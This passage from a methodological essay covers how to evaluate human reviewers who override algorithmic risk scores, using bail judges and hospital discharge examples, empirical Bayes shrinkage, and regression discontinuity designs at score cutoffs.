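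This matters for the bail study because its line slopes slightly downwards. Misconduct among released defendants was 0.05 percentage points lower for each percentage-point increase in the release rate (standard error 0.08), although one would expect it to rise as judges release riskier people. The more lenient judges may have been better at predicting misconduct, or the slope may be noise.

The researchers' best answer is a version that uses the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate at each cutoff, and assumes either the best or the worst about the few remaining defendants. Under these assumptions, between 87% and 90% of judges still do worse than the algorithm. The range is narrow because most of the comparisons take place at the lower cutoffs, where at least one judge usually released everyone. The same check is less helpful for the comparison with the lottery. Even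 the most lenient judges detained a few percent of all defendants, and if 5% of outcomes are unknown, the average risk could be from about 14% to 19%. The judges' 15.9% falls inside that range, so it's unclear whether the typical judge did worse than chance.

### Monotonicity

Economists who study judges usually assume monotonicity, which means that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release, and some others. This assumption lets them work out the risk of the people whom only the more lenient judge would release. In the hospital, the lenient doctors discharged 300 more middle-score patients than the stricter doctors, and 27 more of their patients relapsed. Under monotonicity, those 300 patients had a 9% risk of relapse.

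Suppose instead that the lenient doctors discharged 350 patients whom the stricter doctors would have admitted, and 35 of them relapsed. The lenient doctors also admitted 50 patients whom the stricter doctors would have discharged, and 8 of those would have relapsed if discharged. The differences are still 300 patients and 27 relapses, which again gives 9%, but the risk is 10% in the first group and 16% in the second.

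Monotonicity in effect requires all reviewers to rank cases in the same order and to differ only in the cutoff they use. Two judges with the same release rate would then release the same people and have the same misconduct rate. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu argued in 2022 that monotonicity fails when reviewers differ in skill. They found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it. If the radiologists had all ranked patients in the same order, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer cases.

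The bail judges show a similar pattern. Their misconduct rates did not rise with their release rates, and the misconduct rate at the 90th percentile of judges was 6.6 percentage points higher than at the 10th. Some of that spread is chance, but Angelova and colleagues could not reasonably assume monotonicity in a study meant to measure differences in skill. Their method doesn't need it, because skill makes no difference to the misconduct rate of a judge who releases everyone. It instead requires a stable relationship between leniency and misconduct across judges. This requirement is weaker, but the downward slope suggests it is not trivial.

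### Random assignment and the judges' aims

In the court studied, a core group of full-time judges covers weekday shifts, and other judges cover nights, weekends and holidays. Defendants arrested on a Saturday night may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning, so the researchers compared judges only after adjusting for shift and period. The adjustment assumes that a judge who is lenient on one shift is also lenient on others.

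They then tested whether 21 characteristics of defendants and their cases predicted the leniency of the assigned judge. Taken together, the characteristics did not (p = 0.28). Among defendants recommended for detention, the result was closer to the usual threshold (p = 0.06), which is a mild warning about the group where judges override most often. The test covers only recorded characteristics. The rota is a better reason to believe that the unrecorded ones are balanced too, because nobody picks a judge to suit the defendant. That reason wouldn't hold in many hospitals, where a triage nurse may send the sickest patients to the most experienced doctor.

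The study also treats preventing misconduct as the judges' only legitimate aim, but there is evidence that bail judges think about how their decisions will look. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly after the vote, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She interprets this as a sign that a recommendation protects judges from blame if the decision turns out badly.

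A judge who worries about blame may detain a defendant whose next offence would make the news and release one who is more likely to miss a court date. Training her to predict misconduct better won't change that. Fear of blame probably isn't the main explanation for the bail results, though. Judges have most to fear from violent offences, and 94% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when only arrests for those offences were counted.

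### What the better judges did differently

The researchers put 19 judges in a "high-skill" group and the other 43 in a "low-skill" group. A judge counted as high-skill if the estimated chance that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would qualify. If only 10% of the 62 judges beat the algorithm, about six did, so most of the 19 probably did not. The researchers also sorted the judges by the same misconduct data they then used to compare the groups, so part of the gap between the groups is due to luck. Luck doesn't explain the whole gap, because judges' results in the first half of their cases helped to predict their results in the second half.

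The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, released similar shares of defendants at each score, and gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. To look for other differences, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only those facts. The two models had almost the same misconduct rates. The high-skill judges' actual misconduct rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than their model's, and the low-skill judges' was 2.8 points higher than theirs. This suggests that both groups departed from their usual patterns for reasons outside the algorithm's inputs, and that these reasons improved only the high-skill judges' decisions.

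Some of those reasons were in the pretrial reports. An out-of-state address lowered the chance of release by 9.1 percentage points with a low-skill judge and 3.3 with a high-skill one, although the researchers say it doesn't predict misconduct especially well. High-skill judges were somewhat harsher when the charge involved violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct. But adding the reports' information to the imitations barely changed how well they did, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

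The low-skill judges also seemed to react more to shocking cases. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, her release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 points over the next four shifts. The drop was 5.6 points for low-skill judges, while high-skill judges showed no drop. This is fairly good evidence that judges in general overreact, since release rates soon recovered and the other defendants had nothing to do with the earlier case. The evidence that the two groups differ is weaker (p = 0.06).

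In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the high-skill judges said they gave less weight to race than the other judges did when deciding whether to set money bail, and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Of the background characteristics the researchers examined, only past work as a police officer was associated with lower skill. Experience, a law degree and time as a prosecutor showed no clear link to skill. With so few judges and so many comparisons, some of these patterns could be due to chance, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

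High-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points less often, and more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with the victim. This is a problem for the whole comparison, which assumes that a defendant's behavior after release doesn't depend on which judge released him. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some judges may have had better results because of the conditions they imposed, rather than because they made better decisions about whom to release. The court would still have reason to value those judges, but it would benefit more from copying their conditions than their overrides, and an algorithm that only recommends release or detention could not replace what they do.

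## Estimating the skill of individual reviewers

A hospital manager may want to know which doctors should keep the right to override the algorithm. If the manager ranks doctors by their results, luck will largely determine the order, because most doctors review too few cases.

### League tables and luck

Suppose 50 equally skilled doctors share the hospital's 10,000 patients at random. Each discharges about 154 patients, and on average three to four of them relapse. By chance, we should expect about one doctor to have no relapses and one or two to have eight or more, a relapse rate above 5%. Each doctor makes only about ten permissive overrides. If each override carries an 8% risk of relapse, about 22 of the 50 doctors will have no relapses among their overrides, and about nine will have relapses in at least a fifth of them.

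Bail judges hear more cases and misconduct is more common, but luck still affects their measured rates. The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues averaged about 610 cases each, though some had little more than 100. A judge with 100 cases releases about 83 people, so her misconduct rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the algorithm. In a ranking, the judges with the fewest cases will tend to fill both the top and the bottom places.

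### Shrinkage towards the average

Empirical Bayes methods use all reviewers' results to determine how much weight to give each reviewer's own. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (Walters, 2024) describes three steps: estimating each reviewer's performance and its standard error, using all the estimates to work out how true skill varies across reviewers, and combining that distribution with each reviewer's own estimate.

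As before, $\Delta_j$ is reviewer $j$'s true event rate minus the algorithm's at the same release rate, so lower is better. The analyst sees only an estimate $\hat\Delta_j$ with standard error $s_j$. The simplest model treats both luck and skill as normal:

$$\hat\Delta_j \mid \Delta_j \sim N(\Delta_j, s_j^2), \qquad \Delta_j \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

If luck is independent of skill, their variances add up, so the estimates vary more than true skill does. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the excess:

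$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \hat\Delta_j, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[(\hat\Delta_j - \hat\mu)^2 - s_j^2\right].$$

Suppose the estimates average 2 points and have a variance of 8, and the squared standard errors average 4. The variance of true skill is then 8 − 4 = 4, and its standard deviation is 2 points. For the 50 equally skilled doctors, the same subtraction would leave roughly zero.

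For the third step, Bayes' rule says that the probability density of a true gap $\Delta$, given the estimate, is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat\Delta_j - \Delta)^2}{2s_j^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The exponents add up to a quadratic in $\Delta$, so the result is another normal curve. Completing the square gives its mean $\Delta_j^*$ and variance $v_j$:

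$$\Delta_j^* = w_j\hat\Delta_j + (1-w_j)\mu, \qquad v_j = w_j s_j^2, \qquad w_j = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s_j^2}.$$

The mean is called a shrunken estimate because it pulls each reviewer's result towards the average, and pulls hardest on the noisiest results. The table applies the formula to two reviewers, with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 2$.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | −3 | −2 |
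| Standard error | 3 | 0.8 |
| Weight on own record | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Shrunken estimate | +0.46 | −1.45 |
| Chance of truly beating the algorithm | 39% | 97% |

B is probably better than A, even though A comes first in a league table. At the bail court's release and misconduct rates, A's standard error corresponds to about 180 cases and B's to about 2,500. The last row shows the share of each reviewer's curve that lies below zero. A's curve has a mean of 0.46 points and a standard deviation of 1.66, so 39% of it lies below zero.

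Walters, in *Empirical Bayes Methods*, notes that the shrinkage formula gives the best linear prediction of skill even when skill isn't normally distributed. However, *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models* (2026) warns that widely used shrinkage methods guarantee an improvement only under strong distributional assumptions. Any improvement is also an average over all reviewers. Shrinkage will make the estimate worse for an outstanding reviewer with few cases whose raw result happened to be about right.

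The spread of skill is itself uncertain. With 62 reviewers whose standard errors are all 2, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ runs from about 1.1 to 2.6. A's chance of beating the algorithm is 8% at the lower end and 53% at the upper end. B's chance varies only between 82% and 98%, because it depends mostly on her own record.

### Counting the skilled reviewers

The manager may also ask what share of reviewers beat the algorithm. In the example, the true share is 16%, because zero is one standard deviation below the mean. If every reviewer has a standard error of 2, about 24% of the raw estimates fall below zero, because luck spreads them out. Only 8% of the shrunken estimates do, because the best guesses for each reviewer vary less than the reviewers' true skills. Bonhomme and Weidner (2019), in *Posterior Average Effects*, show that if skill has variance $\sigma^2$ and every weight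 is $w$, the raw estimates have variance $\sigma^2/w$ and the shrunken ones $w\sigma^2$.

Their solution is to average the reviewers' probabilities instead of counting their estimates. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\hat P(\Delta < 0) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta_j^*}{\sqrt{v_j}}\right).$$

For A and B alone, this gives an average of 68%, or an expected 1.36 skilled reviewers out of two, whereas counting shrunken estimates gives one. With many reviewers and normally distributed skill, the average is the correct 16%. Bonhomme and Weidner call such an estimate a posterior average effect. They prove that, ignoring sampling error, this estimate has the smallest worst-case error within a large class of estimators if the true distribution differs from the normal by a limited amount.

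Even the smallest possible error may be large. Suppose a tenth of reviewers are outstanding, at −4, and the rest are at about +2.7. The mean and standard deviation are both still 2, but only 10% of reviewers now beat the algorithm. With standard errors of 2, the posterior average effect is about 15%, close to the 16% that a normal curve implies. With standard errors of 1, it falls to 11%. The method can correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the skill distribution only if the individual records are informative.

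Deconvolution drops the normal assumption about skill and estimates its whole distribution $G$ from the data. One version chooses the distribution that makes the observed estimates most likely:

$$\hat G = \arg\max_G \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log \int \frac{1}{s_j}\,\varphi\left(\frac{\hat\Delta_j - \Delta}{s_j}\right) dG(\Delta),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The share of skilled reviewers is the part of $\hat G$ below zero. This version always produces a few discrete clusters of skill, even if true skill varies smoothly, while others impose a smooth curve. In simulations by Bonhomme and Weidner, posterior average effects were less sensitive to wrong assumptions than either deconvolution or the normal model, though the normal model tended to do best when it was correct.

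The bail study's estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm is a posterior average effect. Deconvolution gave 92%, and both figures are well above the share in the raw estimates. Angelova and colleagues say the deconvolution produces a posterior mean for each judge. If they got the 92% by counting those means, it is probably somewhat too high, because shrunken estimates understate the minority of judges who match or beat the algorithm.

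### Caseload, case mix and drift

The basic formula pulls everyone towards the same average, which is a mistake if busy reviewers differ in skill from occasional ones. That could easily happen in the bail court, which has both full-time and occasional judges. Suppose half the reviewers are occasional and average +3, the other half are busy and average +1, and the standard deviation of skill within each half is 1.73. The overall mean and spread are the same as before. But A is an occasional reviewer, so her shrunken estimate is now +1.5 and she has only a 16% chance of beating the algorithm. If the two averages are swapped, so that the occasional reviewers are the better half, her estimate is 0 and her chance is 50%. B's chance stays between 94% and 98%.

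In *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, Chen (2022) proposes letting the mean and spread of skill vary with the standard error. The simplest version uses the same shrinkage formula, but with $\mu(s_j)$ and $\sigma(s_j)$, the mean and spread for reviewers with similar precision. The full version also estimates the shape of the distribution by deconvolution.

Chen tested the method on estimates, for each US neighbourhood, of how well children from poor families do as adults. Neighbourhoods with few such families have noisy estimates but tend to offer better prospects, so conventional shrinkage pulls their estimates too low. In simulations reported in the latest version of the paper, the new method achieved over 90% of the possible improvement in squared error, compared with 70% on average for conventional shrinkage. For picking the best neighbourhoods, conventional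 shrinkage often did worse than the raw estimates. A court has far fewer judges than the US has neighbourhoods, so its estimates of $\mu(s)$ and $\sigma(s)$ would be rough.

Rare outcomes can create a similar problem. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero to a doctor whose patients had no relapses, so her perfect record gets a weight of 1 and is not shrunk. Calculating every doctor's standard error from the average relapse rate avoids this.

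Shrinkage corrects for luck but not for differences in the cases that reviewers receive. Walters describes the usual adjustment for these differences, which is to regress outcomes on reviewer indicators and the recorded features of each case. This works only if unrecorded risk is unrelated to who handled the case, once recorded features are accounted for. Suppose B's cases were 2 points safer than their recorded features indicated. Correcting for this would bring her raw estimate to 0 and reduce her chance of beating the algorithm from 97% to about 36%. A large caseload makes the problem worse, because the small standard error leads the analyst to trust the biased estimate.

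An error in the algorithm's estimated event rate affects every reviewer at once. It doesn't change their ranking much, but it can change who appears to beat the algorithm. In the bail study, the estimated misconduct rate at the algorithm's own cutoff has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the algorithm's true rate in the example were 1 percentage point higher than estimated, A's chance would rise from 39% to 63%.

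Skill can also change as reviewers gain experience or tire of the job. The 2023 draft of *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models* credits Chetty and colleagues with the first estimates of teacher performance that allow for such drift, and adds evidence that drift matters. An analyst who expects drift should give more weight to recent cases.

Angelova and colleagues checked how well past performance predicts later performance, using the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half of the period. They shrank the first-half estimates and used them to predict second-half results. A judge whose predicted gap was 1 point higher than another's had an actual gap 0.69 points higher on average (standard error 0.27). If skill were stable and the model correct, this figure should be close to 1. The result is consistent with some drift in skill, but the margin of error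 includes 1. If B's advantage over the average reviewer faded at that rate, her predicted gap for the next period would be about −0.4 instead of −1.45.

### Ranking and selecting reviewers

Choosing the best reviewers is harder than estimating how much reviewers differ. In the example with standard errors of 2, 24% of reviewers look better than the algorithm on their raw estimates, but more than half of those are false discoveries, meaning they are not truly better than it.

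The expected share of false discoveries in a selected group is the average probability that a member is not skilled. Selecting both A and B as better than the algorithm gives an expected share of 32%, while selecting only B gives 3%. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, develop selection rules that limit both this share and the number of people selected.

They also point out that the best ranking depends on its purpose. Suppose reviewer C has a raw estimate of 0 and a standard error of 0.5. C's shrunken estimate is +0.12, better than A's, and the two have almost the same chance of beating the algorithm. But A has about a 7% chance of being at least 2 points better than the algorithm, and C has practically none. A court that wants to find an exceptional judge to learn from should therefore examine A more closely, but a court that wants the lowest expected misconduct rate should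 prefer C.

Better statistics can help only to a limited extent. Gu and Koenker consider picking the top tenth when skill is normally distributed and the noise is about as large as the spread of skill. Even a rule that uses the exact distribution of skill may give little better than even odds that a selected person truly belongs in the top tenth.

### Decisions about groups and individuals

Such noisy estimates can still be useful for decisions that affect many reviewers, because individual errors partly average out. Suppose the standard errors are again 2, and a court sends contested cases to the half of its reviewers with the better estimates. The true event rate for this half is about 1.1 points below that of all reviewers, a worthwhile improvement if they perform as well on the cases sent to them. Someone relying on the raw estimates would expect an improvement of 2.3 points and conclude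 that this half beats the algorithm, when on average it does worse by about 0.9 points.

Training can also rely on group comparisons. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's financial resources when they set money bail, because judges in the more skilled group reported giving those resources more weight. But the grouping is crude. About 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm, so a judge with no record would fall near the 90% cutoff that separates the two groups. Being in the high-skill group therefore means roughly that a judge's record makes them look better than a judge with no record. That is enough to look for differences between the groups, but not to certify any individual judge as skilled.

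Taking away the right to override is a harder case. An organisation that wanted to minimize expected events at existing release rates would let reviewers override only if their shrunken estimates were below zero. In the example, 8% of reviewers would keep the right, and about two thirds of them would truly be better than the algorithm. But about two thirds of the reviewers who are truly better would lose it. The organisation might accept those mistakes to get better results overall, but the reviewers who lost the right unfairly would have good reason to object.

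A could object that her estimate gives 69% of the weight to the average of all reviewers and only 31% to her own record. If her raw estimate stayed at −3, she would need about six times as many cases for the probability that she beats the algorithm to reach 95%. Angelova and colleagues consider their estimates generally too imprecise to show how well each judge performs. The evidence for B is much stronger, but it still depends on her having received cases like everyone else's. A court could reasonably use these estimates to decide whose files a senior judge should read first, and then judge the person on what the files contain.

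## Comparing cases on either side of a score cutoff

A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Most algorithms act on a score at a fixed cutoff, so two patients with almost the same score can be treated differently. A hospital's log may therefore contain a useful comparison even if the hospital sends its sickest patients to its best doctors and so can't fairly compare its doctors' results.

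If the organisation decides cases on one side of the cutoff automatically and sends the rest to a person, the comparison measures the effect of human review. If a person decides every case and only the recommendation changes at the cutoff, it measures the effect of the recommendation.

### Continuity and the estimator

Let $V_i$ be the score of case $i$, known as the running variable, and $\xi$ the cutoff. The organisation takes some step, such as asking a doctor to review the case, only if $V_i \ge \xi$. Let $T_i(1)$ be the result with that step and $T_i(0)$ the result without it. The design assumes continuity, which means that the averages of $T_i(1)$ and $T_i(0)$ among cases with a given score don't jump at the cutoff. If doctors review everyone with at least 40 points, patients with 41 points may be slightly riskier than those with 39, but nothing except the review should change abruptly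 at 40. Then

$$\lim_{v \downarrow \xi} E[T \mid V=v] - \lim_{v \uparrow \xi} E[T \mid V=v] = E[T(1) - T(0) \mid V = \xi].$$

Every case above the cutoff is reviewed and its outcome recorded, so as scores fall towards the cutoff, the average outcome approaches the average with review at the cutoff. As scores rise towards the cutoff from below, the average likewise approaches the average without review. Palomba and colleagues credit this finding to a 2001 paper by Hahn and colleagues. The comparison doesn't require positivity, which fails here because at any given score either every case is reviewed or none is. It also works regardless of what the doctors know, because a fixed rule chooses the cases they see.

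To estimate the jump, the analyst fits a straight line on each side, giving more weight to cases near the cutoff. On the upper side, the line solves

$$(\hat a_+, \hat b_+) = \arg\min_{a,b} \sum_{i:\,V_i \ge \xi} K\left(\frac{V_i - \xi}{h}\right)\big(T_i - a - b(V_i - \xi)\big)^2,$$

where $K$ is a weight that shrinks with distance and the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly. The height of this line at the cutoff is $\hat a_+$. A second line fitted to the cases below gives $\hat a_-$, and the estimated effect is $\hat a_+ - \hat a_-$. A small bandwidth leaves few cases and a noisy estimate. With a large one, distant cases can tilt the line and bias its height at the cutoff. Standard software chooses a bandwidth that balances the two errors.

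### Cutoffs that bring in a reviewer

Suppose the hospital starts automatically discharging patients who score below 40, while doctors review everyone else. The algorithm recommends discharge on both sides of the cutoff. Just below it, 3.5% of patients relapse. Just above it, doctors admit 20% of patients, and 2.3% of all patients relapse. For every 100 patients at the cutoff, the doctors therefore use 20 admissions to prevent 1.2 relapses. If discharged, 6% (1.2/20) of the patients they admitted would have relapsed, compared with 2.9% (2.3/80) of those they sent home.

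Unconfoundedness would require these two rates to be equal for patients with the same logged features. Here the analyst can estimate both, because the hospital sends home everyone just below the cutoff and observes their outcomes, including those of patients like the ones doctors admit. As before, cases where the doctor agrees with the recommendation contribute nothing to the effect of review, so dividing that effect by the override rate gives the average value of an override. With a loss of $c$ per admission, that value is $0.06 - c$.

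However, the estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 patients on each side, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 more relapses per 100 patients to 2.7 fewer. Fitting sloping lines instead of comparing averages roughly doubles the standard error. The calculation also assumes that reviewed discharges don't come with extra care, such as a follow-up call.

Palomba and colleagues apply the design to systems that pass some cases from a model to a person. Such a system computes a deferral score, which estimates whether the person is more likely than the model to be right, and passes on every case above a cutoff. They use this score as the running variable and count a result as 1 if the final answer is correct. The jump at the cutoff is then the gain in accuracy from using the person instead of the model. An outside auditor can estimate this gain even if the system's owner withholds the model's answers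 for the cases passed to the person.

They tested seven of these systems on one synthetic dataset and four real ones, which covered everyday images, galaxies, hate speech and chest X-rays. For each system they set nine cutoffs, at which the model kept 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of cases. In the synthetic data, with the most accurate system, the person was 36 percentage points less accurate than the model at the cutoff where the model kept 20% of cases, and 49 points more accurate at the cutoff where it kept 60%. The difference was unclear at the cutoffs where the model kept 40% or 50%, and the system as a whole was most accurate in that range.

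This pattern makes sense because a small move in the cutoff affects only the cases next to it. Passing on a few more cases raises accuracy if people do better than the model on those cases, and passing on fewer raises it if they do worse. An organisation that also counts the cost of its reviewers' time should stop passing on cases somewhat earlier, when the gain in accuracy is no longer worth that cost.

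The average over all cases can differ greatly from the result at a cutoff. In the same synthetic data, the person was 9.5 points more accurate than the model overall but much less accurate at some cutoffs. A manager who knew only the average might send people many cases that the model handles better.

Most of the results on the real data were not statistically significant. One exception was hate speech, where one system passed about a tenth of the posts to people, who were 35 points more accurate than the model at the cutoff. In the galaxy data, the significant effects were negative because the model was better than the people. Palomba and colleagues suggest that their test sets were too small and that people and models often differed little near the cutoff. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they also required a p-value below about 0.000075, so they could easily have missed a real but moderate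 effect.

### Cutoffs that change only the recommendation

If a person makes the decision on both sides of the cutoff, neither side shows what would happen without overrides, so the jump at the cutoff doesn't measure the value of overrides. It can still reveal the risk of some of the people reviewers detained.

In an invented bail court, the algorithm recommends release below a cutoff score and detention above it. Judges release 88% of defendants just below the cutoff and 74% of those just above it. Misconduct falls from 10.9% to 8.9% of all defendants, including those in jail. The recommendation divides defendants near the cutoff into three groups.

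| Defendants near the cutoff | Share | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Released under either recommendation | 74% | 8.9/74 = 12% |
| Released only if the algorithm recommends release | 14% | (10.9 − 8.9)/14 = 14% |
| Detained under either recommendation | 12% | Unknown |

Just above the cutoff, the 74% of defendants who were released are permissive overrides. Their risk is about 12%, compared with about 14% for the defendants whose release depended on the recommendation. So the people judges released against the advice were somewhat safer than the people they detained because of it. This comparison isn't possible with an ordinary log, which has no outcomes for detained defendants.

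The risk of the remaining 12% is still unknown because judges detained them on both sides of the cutoff. Their detentions below the cutoff are restrictive overrides. The defendants released against the recommendation were safer on average than everyone detained just above the cutoff if and only if the risk of this 12% is above about 9%.

These figures rely on continuity for both misconduct and the judges' decisions, and on the usual convention that detained defendants commit no misconduct. They also require a form of monotonicity: no judge releases a defendant because the algorithm recommended detention. This assumption is easier to believe than the monotonicity assumption used to compare judges, because it concerns how one judge responds to advice rather than whether different judges rank defendants alike.

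The exclusion restriction, which requires the recommendation to affect misconduct only by changing who is released, is more doubtful. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain may also add supervision or set bail. In the mid-Atlantic bail data, 82% of the defendants released against the recommendation had to pay money bail, compared with 32% of those released as recommended. Those figures cover all scores, so some of the gap reflects differences in defendants' risk, and Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that money bail doesn't affect misconduct among people who are released. But in the invented court, the difference between 12% and 14% would disappear if tougher conditions above the cutoff reduced misconduct among released defendants by just 0.4 percentage points.

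Sampling error is an even bigger problem. With 2,000 defendants on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the 14% runs from about 1% to 27%. The court would need roughly 80,000 defendants on each side to distinguish 14% from 12% reliably, even if it only compared averages. It therefore needs far fewer cases to estimate how strongly judges respond to advice than to tell whether their overrides are well chosen.

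### The cutoff in the mid-Atlantic court

Angelova and colleagues found that the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the city's algorithm switched from recommending release to recommending detention. It fell by 16.3 points for the judges they classed as high-skill and 13.1 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.385). The less skilled judges therefore don't seem to do worse simply because they ignore the algorithm more.

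The recommendation may not explain all of the 14-point fall, because the score that judges see also rises from 5 to 6 at the cutoff. A judge might react to the 6 even if the report contained no recommendation. An analyst could check whether the release rate also falls between displayed scores of 4 and 5. Neither score leads to a recommendation to detain, though the recommended supervision might change between them.

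Other organisations attach several rules to one cutoff. At Allegheny County's threshold for mandatory investigation, for example, workers saw a different label and needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the report. The jump then measures the combined effect of the rules. If one of them affects outcomes directly, as when a court puts an electronic monitor on everyone above the cutoff, the analyst can't use the jump to estimate the risk of the people whose decision changed. If the other rules were in force before the algorithm's recommendations began, subtracting the jump from that earlier period may isolate the effect of the recommendations.

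Some discontinuity studies of judges use a date as the cutoff instead of a score. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after a large Texas county changed its policy on risk scores. Their running variable is the booking date, so they estimate the effect of the policy on everyone booked around that time, not the effect of a recommendation on defendants near a score threshold.

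### Whole-number scores

Continuity concerns scores arbitrarily close to the cutoff, but the closest possible scores in the bail data are 18 on one side and 19 on the other. Angelova and colleagues used a local randomization approach, which treats cases in a narrow window around the cutoff as if chance had put them on one side or the other. This works if defendants whose scores differ by one point have almost the same risk.

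Even a small difference in risk between defendants on either side of the cutoff can distort the estimate. Suppose that in the invented court, one extra point on the score adds half a percentage point to the risk of defendants whom judges would release whatever the recommendation. The misconduct rate among all defendants just above the cutoff would then be about 9.3% instead of 8.9%. The estimated risk of those whose release depended on the recommendation would fall from 14% to about 11.6%, although their true risk hadn't changed. Fitting a line on each side can correct for such a trend, but the analyst has to assume that the line holds between the last score below the cutoff and the first one above it.

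The hospital log has much coarser scores, recorded only as three groups. Between the middle-score and high-score groups, the share of patients whom doctors discharge falls from 75% to 25%, and relapses fall from 4.35% to 2% of all patients. The same calculation gives a risk of 4.7% for patients whose discharge depended on the recommendation. That is lower than the relapse rates among discharged patients in the two groups, which are 5.8% and 8%. The estimate is probably low because high-score patients are riskier to begin with, so the groups aren't comparable, rather than because doctors followed the advice mainly for the safest patients. The hospital should log the detailed scores as well as the groups.

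### The approximate propensity score

Many algorithms have no single score and cutoff. A recommendation may depend on dozens of inputs, and the boundary between "admit" and "discharge" may be too complicated to describe. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) extends the discontinuity design to such algorithms. It cites earlier work that found natural experiments in particular kinds of algorithm, including a 2018 study by Cowgill on supervised learning.

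Let $A(x)$ be the probability that the algorithm recommends intervening in a case with inputs $x$. For a deterministic algorithm, this is always 0 or 1. The approximate propensity score is the average of $A$ over a shrinking ball around $x$:

$$p^A(x) = \lim_{\delta \to 0} E[A(U_\delta)],$$

where $U_\delta$ is a point picked at random, with equal chances everywhere, from the ball of radius $\delta$ centred on $x$. Far from the boundary, every nearby case gets the same recommendation, so the score is 0 or 1. On a smooth stretch of the boundary, half of the ball lies on each side and the score is one half. Narita and Yata prove that the data identify the effect of a decision at $x$, among cases where the decision depends on the recommendation, if and only if this score is strictly between 0 and 1.

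In practice, the analyst keeps $\delta$ small but not zero and estimates the score by simulation.

1. Rescale every input to have a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. For each case, draw many random points from the ball around its inputs, run the algorithm on them, and let $p_i$ be the share that get a recommendation to intervene.
3. Keep only the cases with $p_i$ strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Use the recommendation $A_i$ as an instrument for the decision $H_i$, controlling for $p_i$:

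$$H_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 A_i + \gamma_2 p_i + \nu_i, \qquad Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 H_i + \beta_2 p_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The first equation estimates how much the recommendation changes decisions. The second uses only the variation in decisions that comes from the recommendation to estimate $\beta_1$, the effect of decisions on outcomes. In the invented court, where $H_i$ indicates detention, $\beta_1$ would be about −14 percentage points.

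With a single score, the procedure reduces to something familiar. The share of the interval from $v-\delta$ to $v+\delta$ that lies above the cutoff is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{v - \xi}{2\delta},$$

so controlling for $p$ is the same as fitting a line in the score, with one slope for both sides, to the cases within $\delta$ of the cutoff. With many inputs, $p$ plays a similar role by measuring roughly how far a case is from the boundary. The analyst never has to find the boundary itself, and can use cases from all along it.

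The method needs the exclusion restriction, and the analyst must be able to run the algorithm on invented inputs. The analyst can't do this if a vendor keeps its model secret or a hospital overwrites old versions. Some inputs must also vary continuously. If a deterministic algorithm uses only whole numbers, such as counts of prior arrests, a small enough ball around a case contains no other possible case.

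Narita and Yata applied the method to US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the government allocated with a formula based on hospital characteristics. Eligibility increased a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. An ordinary regression suggested that each extra $1 million let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. Using eligibility as an instrument without the approximate propensity score gave an estimate of 3.25 more patients. With the score, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, which Narita and Yata interpret as little or no effect. The application doesn't involve overrides, but it shows how misleading a comparison of eligible and ineligible hospitals can be if it includes hospitals far from the boundary.

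### Manipulated inputs

Continuity fails if people can choose which side of the cutoff a case falls on. Suppose 1,000 patients score just below the hospital's cutoff for review and 1,000 score just above it, and each group has an average relapse risk of 5% if sent home. Nurses who want a doctor to see certain patients record their symptoms as slightly worse, which moves 50 patients with a 20% risk from just below the cutoff to just above it. The average risk is then 4.2% below the cutoff and 5.7% above it. An analyst who doesn't know this would underestimate how many relapses the reviews prevent, or even conclude that they cause some.

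Reviewers can do this in practice. Some of Allegheny County's call workers reran the algorithm with slightly different data, and Australian assessors have been gaining the power to edit completed assessments. If the log keeps every run, the analyst can use the first score instead of the last, though this doesn't help if staff skewed the inputs from the start.

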